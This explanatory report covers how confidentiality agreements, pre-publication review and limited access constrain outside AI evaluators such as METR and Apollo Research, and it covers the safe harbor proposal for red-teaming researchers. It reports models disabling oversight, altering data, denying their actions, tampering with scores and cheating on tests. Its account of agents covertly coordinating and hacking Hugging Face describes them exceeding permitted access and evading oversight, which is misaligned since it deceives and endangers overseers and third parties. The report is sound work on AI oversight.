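# Independence of outside AI evaluators working under confidentiality agreements and company review

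## How outside evaluators came to work on the companies' terms, 2023 to 2025

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its safety practices. Some are private, such as METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. Others are government bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which began as "AI Safety Institutes". Between them, these evaluators look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for signs that a model deceives people. Companies often summarise the results in a system card, the document that describes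 a new model and its tests.

Evaluators need the companies' consent because the companies hold most of what there is to examine. Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer, and testing a model whose weights (the trained numbers that make it work) are free to download requires no permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the nonprofit's model reports and marks three of them "no company involvement". Those three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with downloadable weights. The other twelve, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, came from partnerships with those companies. Before release, only the company can supply a working copy or share its internal documents on training, test results and known weaknesses. The same goes for the full chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Customers of OpenAI's reasoning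 models see only a summary. Researchers with no agreement can use only the public product, and they risk losing their accounts.

### Four ways the terms can bend a result

A company chooses which version of a model an evaluator gets, with which tools and for how many days. Suppose an evaluator has five days with a new model and spends three of them discovering that its own test software sends commands in a format the model never saw in training. The published score is low and understates what the model can do, even though nobody has lied.

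Confidentiality limits what readers learn, even when the evaluator has seen a lot. Evaluators usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal information the company has shared in confidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's contracts, which treat as confidential any non-public information about OpenAI's business, customers and technology, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the contract itself. For example, an evaluator might find nothing worrying in its own tests, then hear from the company's engineers that the same model switched off a monitor during an internal trial. The evaluator might get permission to publish its test results but would have to keep the trial secret, so its report would be accurate but omit the incident.

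Pre-publication review gives a company the right to read a report before release and to comment on it, request cuts or withhold approval. OpenAI's contracts require "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The company gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as the purposes, and it reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 on that basis. If a draft concluded that a model "can probably" plan an attack on a power company, a reviewer might ask for "may, under some conditions", which is defensible, and for another sentence on the limits of the test, which is accurate. After a dozen such requests, the warning would be hard to find. Evaluators also show companies drafts that don't report test results. METR (2026) sent several AI companies its post about two security incidents in its own computer systems before publishing it, and made minor wording changes after their feedback.

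An evaluator that depends on a company for future access or money may soften its reports even if no contract requires it to. Suppose a small evaluator finishes a report in May and hopes for early access to the company's next model in July. It might choose the gentler of two fair summaries without being asked, and no outsider could show that it had done so. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models. Some decline, and the company says that no payment depends on the results. METR takes no fees but accepts access and free usage, which can be worth a lot of money. In March 2026, a thief used one of METR's access keys to run up about $600,000 of usage in three weeks, on credits that a developer had donated. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so much.

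### The case for confidentiality

The companies have legitimate reasons to want secrecy, most of which the evaluators accept, and the most concrete is security. According to METR, hackers probed its public systems with the help of AI agents in May 2026 and tried to phish its staff, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. METR found no sign that they reached non-public data, but it did find that some sensitive model outputs had been stored by mistake in a database that a bug left open to exploitation. A company that gives an evaluator a model with its safeguards removed is relying on the evaluator's computer security as well as its discretion.

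Trade secrets are another reason for confidentiality. METR puts architectures, training processes and release dates in its most sensitive class of company data, and any of them would be valuable to a rival. The same class includes "internal incidents", though, which the public has an interest in knowing about. Some information is dangerous in itself. A detailed account of how a safeguard works helps people get round it, and a list of the questions on which a model gave good advice about pathogens would help someone who wanted to misuse them. Confidentiality also protects customers. An evaluator who studies how a company catches misuse may need to see what real users typed, and those users never agreed to let outsiders read it.

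*How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes how the nonprofit keeps these secrets day to day. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews.

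Under the policy, staff who comment on AI companies may draw only on public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid saying that no company is close to some capability. Confirming that METR does not have access to something also counts as a slip, because listeners could work out by elimination what it does have access to. These rules are sensible for an organisation that holds other people's secrets, but they mean that outsiders cannot infer anything from METR's silence, since it may have found no problem, had no access, or lacked permission to speak.

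*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers, sets out the companies' own position. It recommends confidentiality agreements, strict data handling and "only the minimum information necessary". It argues that outside assessment should complement internal testing, never replace it, because a company's own teams know their systems best and few outside organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. But it also lists independent judgment among the marks of a good assessment, and acknowledges that outsiders who run their own tests typically need more hands-on access than those who check the company's tests.

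No neutral party decides how much information is necessary. In the practice the Forum describes, developers engage assessors at the times and depths the developers think useful. The contracts also restrict more than the usual reasons for secrecy justify. An evaluator can normally say "we think this model is riskier than the company does" without revealing a training method or a customer's name. Yet under OpenAI's excerpts, all outputs of a non-public model are confidential, as is anything the evaluator made by using it. The definition of a non-public model includes "versions and snapshots" that the company has not released. Read literally, that could cover tests of an early version, which is what evaluators have often had, even after the finished model is on sale. However, one excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, though not for trade secrets.

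### METR's 2023 pilots and the year that followed

The first prominent tests of this kind took place in early 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. METR later published a post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, to correct many people's impression that an independent auditor was now checking the leading companies.

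METR should not be considered to have "audited" either model. Its work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations, all under NDA. It had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies, so it could not have warned the public if it had found something alarming in GPT-4. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release.

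METR also lacked the access for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's system card, which the post quotes, METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment of the launched model's risky capabilities would need experiments with both fine-tuning and the final version, but it released the model without them.

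Over the next year the companies barely used outside evaluators. As of May 2024, public information suggested that METR had had no special access since the first half of 2023. The clearest recent case of a company sharing a model with a specialist evaluator before release was Google DeepMind's minimal sharing with the UK institute. Google DeepMind had also let external groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and turn its safety filters down or off.

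One explanation was the engineering work required. Anthropic had said that working with METR took "significant science and engineering support" on its side. The practical problems were ordinary. Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment system, METR needed the model to stay up and run fast under proper access controls, and the contact people on both sides kept changing as the teams grew. Most of the set-up work is needed only once, so another evaluation should then take little effort.

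The other explanation was the evaluators' limited capacity. METR could not promise to test every leading company's models at short notice, which companies understandably found annoying. But people at METR thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger constraint than METR's size. Several useful kinds of oversight need very little labour, such as commenting on a company's draft safety policy, going through a checklist of good testing practice, or placing one METR employee inside the company to observe, so a shortage of evaluators does not explain why companies offered so few of these.

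### What limited access stopped evaluators from concluding

Pre-release testing picked up again in the second half of 2024, and the evaluators' reports came with caveats. METR had access to OpenAI's o1-preview for six days that September. It found that o1-preview and its smaller sibling o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, "though we could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". That qualification makes the result much less reassuring, because a test score gives only a minimum for what a model can do. Calling a model safe because it is too weak to do harm requires knowing the upper limit of its abilities. Establishing that limit takes time, because evaluators have to find and fix everything that makes the model fail for trivial reasons.

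The full o1 model, released in December 2024, shows how large the uncertainty can be. METR tested an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the model did about as well as humans given two hours per task, once METR had adapted the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. METR did not consider this a good upper bound on the model's abilities. It estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR also had no information about the tool formats the model had learned in training, though OpenAI could presumably have provided it easily.

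Apollo Research tested o1 for scheming without access to its chain of thought. It gave the model a goal and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. When strongly instructed to pursue its goal, o1 tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases and secretly altered data in 19%. To learn why, Apollo had to ask the model for short summaries of its reasoning. These are a poor substitute for the chain of thought, given that o1 denied its actions or made up false explanations in 99% of the follow-up interviews.

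OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after METR had evaluated earlier checkpoints over 15 days. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) summarises METR's results in the company's own words. METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. On one task, which asked for faster code, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. This raised the question of sandbagging, where a model hides its full abilities. METR saw no sign of it in o3's outputs, "but it wouldn't necessarily be detectable there". According to the summary, a reliable check would likely require access to the model's internal reasoning.

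One source on how typical these conditions were is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects the test durations that companies and evaluators have made public. An AI model did much of the research, with spot checks, so individual entries deserve some caution. The list also leaves out tests of undisclosed length.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access or testing time |
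|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | access 7 days before launch |
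| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also quoted there, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. For Claude Opus 4.6, which launched on February 5, Apollo received a first checkpoint on January 24 and a second on January 26. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it "decided to not provide any formal assessment" and produced no findings.

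Some of the uncertainty would remain even if outside evaluators had ideal terms. OpenAI says in the *o1 System Card* that its own risk tests also give only a lower bound, although its staff had full access. Access for outside evaluators improved in 2025. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to the chain of thought and let biology and cybersecurity testers use versions without the usual safeguards. These changes were voluntary, and OpenAI could reverse them.

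### The government institutes

Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, so these two at least don't need money from the companies, but they still need access to the companies' models. The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, by then renamed CAISI, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements provide for tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. MeriTalk, a government technology trade outlet, reports that CAISI has renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

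It is much less clear who has the final say over what the institutes publish. OpenAI has released parts of its contracts with private assessors, but it is still an open question whether a company has similar rights over a report by CAISI or UK AISI, and how much the two institutes must keep confidential.

Their published work is easier to judge. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI released a joint technical report on o1, while OpenAI's system card for the same model mentioned their tests but left out the results. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says the institutes worked "during a limited period of pre-deployment access". The full report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) calls its findings preliminary and partial, and warns that a later version of the model might give different ones. It also says the results should not be taken as any indication of whether the model is "safe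 or appropriate for release". This is an honest description of a short test on an unfinished model, but it leaves out the judgment that most readers would want from a public safety body. OpenAI made the release decision alone.

Public funding frees evaluators from depending on fees, but they still depend on voluntary access. Public funding also exposes them to politics, as events in 2026 showed. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Readers can therefore learn less about the terms on which the American government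 tests AI models than they can about OpenAI's terms from its contract excerpts.

In late September, the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI could test them, and the reason given was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time within a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). UK AISI had tested models from both companies before release, but its public budget did not enable it to require access to later ones.

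The American centre's independence came into question in November. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The story relies on unnamed sources, and a request about whom the staff report to is not evidence that anyone changed a finding.

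## The 2024 safe harbor proposal for researchers without an agreement

Researchers who test a public AI product through an ordinary account sign no NDA and can publish their results without showing the company a draft. But they must accept the terms of service, which often forbid the tests that safety research requires. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described this problem and proposed a remedy. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Most of the paper's 23 authors were academics, and one was an artist whom an AI company had repeatedly banned.

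A company's usage policy lists what customers may not ask its model for, such as hate speech or malware. To test the model's safeguards, a researcher has to ask for these things. Doing so violates the policy and therefore breaches the terms of service, so the company may close the account or sue. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it omits most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but researchers could not know in advance whether it would be lax for them.

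Losing an account can disrupt more than one study, since a researcher's other projects often depend on the same access. The proposal reports that researchers responded by choosing safer topics or by sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and attack on their own computers. This account comes from informal discussions among the proposal's authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who was deterred entirely by the legal uncertainty, so it can't be used to estimate how much research was never done.

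### Reid Southen's bans from Midjourney

The paper's main named example is Reid Southen, one of its own authors. Working with the scientist Gary Marcus, he found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning it could produce images very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney banned him twice after he first reported results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues report that he got no warning or justification, that the lost fees soon reached hundreds of dollars, and that Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

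Midjourney also changed its terms, threatening legal action or a permanent ban for trying to violate other people's copyright and warning infringers that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Southen finished the research despite the bans. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) notes this and questions how much the bans hindered the work. Southen and Marcus's article did not say that opening new accounts had taken much time or money, and the safe harbor paper cited nothing to support its figure for the lost fees. The Office also observed that Midjourney's new threat of legal action was not aimed at Southen specifically. Midjourney's position is easier to understand than its silence, because a researcher who generates near-copies of famous images to prove a point looks the same on its servers as a customer who wants the near-copies. A workable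 safe harbor has to give the company a way to tell them apart.

### How seven companies' policies compared

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. This is part of what they found:

| Company | Safe harbor beyond security research | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users reasons | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
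| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Partial | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |

None of the seven companies had a full safe harbor, and the four marked "partial" offered different protections. Anthropic and Meta protected traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere's usage policy allowed adversarial attacks if the researcher reported the results, but made no legal promise. OpenAI came closest to a full safe harbor. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors found it unclear what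 these terms covered.

### The legal half of the proposal

The legal safe harbor addresses two American laws in particular. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who use its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

Under the proposal, a company promises not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy (its published rules for reporting flaws). It agrees to treat the research as authorised under the first law and to bring no claim under the second. It also waives any terms of use that would prohibit the work, but only for the research. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was done in good faith.

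In return, the researcher tests only the systems that the policy covers and reports flaws promptly. The researcher keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would break the law. The researcher must not disrupt the service or harm other users. If a test exposes someone's private data, the researcher has to stop, report it at once and delete every copy. These duties are much lighter than those in the contracts that evaluators such as METR sign. The company gets time to fix the flaw but no right to approve the findings or request changes.

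The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise, it could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. Researchers could instead defend their conduct in court by citing rules published beforehand.

### Keeping accounts open

A promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has lost access to the model, so under the technical safe harbor the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts that researchers use in good faith. It also agrees not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests, and to restore any account it suspended by mistake.

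The authors suggested two ways to decide which researchers should qualify. One is to let universities, nonprofits or government bodies vet researchers in advance. Each approved organisation would give its researchers access through its own keys, the credentials that connect software to a model. The company could then trace misuse to the organisation, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan played a similar role in social media research, as a trusted intermediary for access to Meta's user data. For AI, the authors proposed starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme through which companies already gave researchers free credits. They recognised that a company could defeat the purpose by accepting only a few partners or excluding its critics.

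The other way the paper proposes is a fair appeal after a suspension. Before starting, researchers would register their names, institutions, keys, timeline and any forbidden topics they plan to test. When the company's systems flag an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account as usual if there is none. Otherwise, they would check that the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, that the violations match the registered plan, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. If the company is still worried, it could suspend the account but would have to tell the researcher's institution why. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within a fixed time such as 30 days.

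This might not have helped Southen, because the first check is for a recognised institution. The paper lists a university or other organisation for nearly all its authors but none for him. Journalists, artists and hobbyists find real flaws, and a system that relies on institutions to vouch for people would tend to exclude them.

### Why the authors distrust company access programmes

Some companies already ran programmes that gave chosen researchers free credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues welcome these but consider them no substitute for a safe harbor. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances, and people without connections might not even get a rejection. The programmes also had too little money and too few staff to handle the applications. Above all, the company chooses who gets in, so researchers who want to stay in the programme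 have a reason to keep on good terms with it. The evidence for favouritism is again based on impressions, and a backlog may explain some of the silence. But even if every company chose fairly, researchers would still depend on the company's goodwill, as METR and some other evaluators do.

### Could bad actors claim the protection?

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" responds that the protection depends on how people behave and covers nobody automatically. Someone who extracts instructions for making malware and then uses them has broken the rules and could not regain protection by calling it research. This seems right for the legal safe harbor. Companies could still sue criminals, and prosecutors could still charge them because a company's promise covers only its own civil claims.

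The technical half of the proposal is harder to defend, because the company has to act while the account is still in use. If it waits to find out whether a customer is a researcher, the model may already have given out something dangerous. Registration in advance reduces this risk but does not remove it. A dishonest person can work at a respectable institution, and a thief can steal an honest institution's key, as happened to METR in 2026. The paper says that the proposal needs to engage more robustly with counterarguments and that the trade-offs deserve empirical study.

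The safe harbor's conditions look sufficient for research on subjects such as racial bias or copyrighted images, where an unnecessary answer does little damage. But a detailed answer about pathogens could do great harm even if the person asking turned out to be a fraud and lost the account the next day, so there is a good argument for vetting people first in such cases.

### What a safe harbor leaves untouched

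The proposal concerns products that the public can already use. It gives nobody access to unreleased models, so it cannot inform the decision to release one. It also doesn't give researchers access to a company's internal evidence, such as training records, test results and incident reports. The authors noted that even for released products, rigorous work often requires a model version that stays the same or access to the model's internal workings, and companies rarely provide either.

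A safe harbor also doesn't release evaluators from an NDA, because the company waives only its terms of use and usage policies. METR would still have needed permission to publish what it learned in confidence. Evaluators who work inside a company need a different kind of protection against retaliation.

### The open letter and the copyright request

An open letter supporting the proposal gathered more than 350 signatures from researchers and advocates, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Leading developers had already made a similar promise at the White House in July 2023, when they committed to encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, people behind the proposal wrote in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists that few companies had kept that commitment.

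In 2023, before the safe harbor proposal, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office to exempt research on bias in generative AI from section 1201. A group of academics, including several who co-wrote the safe harbor paper, joined the proceeding and tried to widen the request to "trustworthiness" research in general. So did the Hacking Policy Council, which works on the law of security research. In October 2024 the Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of its recommendations (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024).

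The U.S. Copyright Office called the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright. It refused an exemption from section 1201, which prohibits breaking technical locks, mainly because it did not think the section was blocking the researchers. It reasoned that neither opening a new account after a ban nor writing a clever prompt breaks a technical lock. In its view, the obstacle was that companies control their own services and can exclude whomever they like, and it quoted the safe harbor paper's statement that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. A Commerce Department agency disagreed in part and supported an exemption, arguing that tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions could count as breaking a lock.

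The refusal was therefore only a partial defeat, because the Office was telling researchers that they probably didn't need an exemption. But the refusal did not change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the terms of service. The Office also found the evidence that fear of lawsuits had deterred anyone weak, and it found no specific example of a project that researchers had dropped because of section 1201.

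The evidence about suspensions was better. In one study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), the researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment partly because repeated attempts got their accounts suspended. They did not report any trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. At a workshop three days after the final rule, Harley Geiger, the Hacking Policy Council's coordinator, said real-life examples of chilled research would be very helpful, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

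### The 2025 paper and the policies of 2026

In March 2025, many of the same people published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors that Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The paper repeats the call for safe harbors and also addresses how flaws are reported. Researchers who find a flaw often tell nobody, or only one company, although the same trick may work on several companies' models. The paper proposes a standard report form with steps for reproducing the flaw and, where relevant, figures on how often it appears. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company and publish it after a delay. In April 2025 the team was planning a prototype website for the forms and discussing a pilot of the centre, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025).

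*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* ranks evaluations by independence. It reserves "third-party" for work by researchers who have no contract with the company, and calls contracted work "second-party". By that standard, much of what METR and Apollo Research do for AI companies would be second-party evaluation.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who report security flaws, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026), a standard promise that AI developers can adopt. It is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. A developer that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue, even if the researcher bypasses technical protections. The definition of good faith excludes people who demand payment for their findings or copy a system to build a competitor. The statement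 contains no explicit promise to keep researchers' accounts open and no appeals process.

Anthropic's protection is narrower. In the bug bounty policy it posted on HackerOne in May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if they keep to the rules, but it still has the discretion that the 2024 paper objected to. The programme excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, although Anthropic invites people to report them by email. Researchers who find a security flaw may not disclose it to anyone until Anthropic confirms in writing, and the policy itself sets no deadline for that.

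OpenAI started a separate reward programme for safety problems in March 2026. It covers, for example, hidden text that makes an AI agent leak a user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks are again out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk, which researchers must apply to join. Neither the announcement (OpenAI, 2026) nor OpenAI's disclosure page contains a promise about lawsuits or suspensions. The disclosure page refers researchers to the bug bounty rules, and it is unclear whether the 2024 protection for "academic model safety research" is still in force.

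## METR's reports under company review and redaction, 2025 to 2026

METR had no right to publish anything from its 2023 pilots. By August 2025 it was publishing detailed reports under its own name, but the company whose model it had tested read them first. METR disclosed the terms of its GPT-5 evaluation in a "note on independence" in the report. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the redactions, which covered details of a questionnaire METR had given OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that OpenAI received six days before publication. Sato said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

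METR called the questionnaire an "assurance checklist". It covered things that METR could not settle by testing, such as whether training had encouraged the model to hide its abilities. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

In November 2025, METR summarized similar answers in its report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said, for example, that it had put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true.

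Part of that report also relies on confidential information from OpenAI that METR could not describe. METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, measured by how long the tasks they could complete would take a human expert. It calculated a worst case of about 13.5 hours and adopted a more cautious limit of 20 hours, which it believed was justified partly because of the confidential information.

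### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR did the November evaluation under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block us" from publishing conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

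That footnote is frank, but readers see it only in a report that OpenAI has approved. If OpenAI had blocked a report, METR could still have published any results that depended only on access that had since become public, so OpenAI could not have suppressed every test result for a released model.

In 2025, Anthropic tried a different arrangement. It wrote its own report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR reviewed the unredacted text, as METR (2025) noted in its November progress report. The public could read only a redacted version. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

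### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with the full chain of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could use, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

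METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents did not have the means to make such a deployment very hard to stop.

Each company could also leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the process and left.

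METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledged that this had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This is a bigger concession than leaving out weak claims, which is normal editing, because METR has seen inside all four companies but doesn't help readers who want to know which is most careful.

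METR did not have these better terms for its next evaluation. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA, and OpenAI again had to approve METR's post. METR (2026) repeated that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of those conclusions.

The results were still unflattering. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. If METR counted the cheating as failure, Sol could complete about half of the tasks that take a human 11 hours. If it counted the cheating as success, that task length rose beyond 270 hours, so METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

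### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found an unauthorised way to communicate and worked together to cheat on the tests. About 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

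OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their evidence came from its last week. The two sides also agreed on seven questions in advance, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six of the questions were close to ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the other, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour, and METR found that it had. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be hacked in the intended way, and agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. The finding is useful, but it also shifts some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

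The agreement left out three harder questions from METR's earlier proposal: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

Relevant incidents also occurred outside the agreed dates. OpenAI disclosed in a conference presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. In June, METR had called it reassuring that OpenAI was detecting and sharing incidents of bad behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something more serious. METR's June post did not mention the message boards, and it is unclear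 whether OpenAI knew about them at the time.

The investigators could not use the main model involved, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could read what the model had done but could not run it again under different conditions to find out why. METR also had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's systems and had to request it. It received about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought and interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

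METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models because there was too much material for three people to read in six days. Most of the analysis was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. METR noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would have detected them.

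Under the agreement, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work in outline. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

### What the redaction summary statement tells readers

If a company can cut anything non-public, it can remove an important fact and any mention of the removal. METR tries to prevent this with a redaction summary statement at the head of the report. METR and the company first try to agree on wording in the text that describes each important redaction. If they can't agree, METR can qualify the statement to warn readers that something important is missing. The Hugging Face report has an unqualified statement that, except where the text notes a redaction, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

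METR could not honestly publish that sentence if it knew that OpenAI had made an important cut and hidden it. However, METR alone decides which cuts are important, and it considers only whether they affect its own conclusions. A detail that made no difference to the seven questions might matter a great deal to a regulator with a different question. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims from the Frontier Risk Report, and METR still published an unqualified statement. The statement also does not cover evidence that METR never received, or a sentence that METR softened on its own initiative.

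### What changed in the drafts

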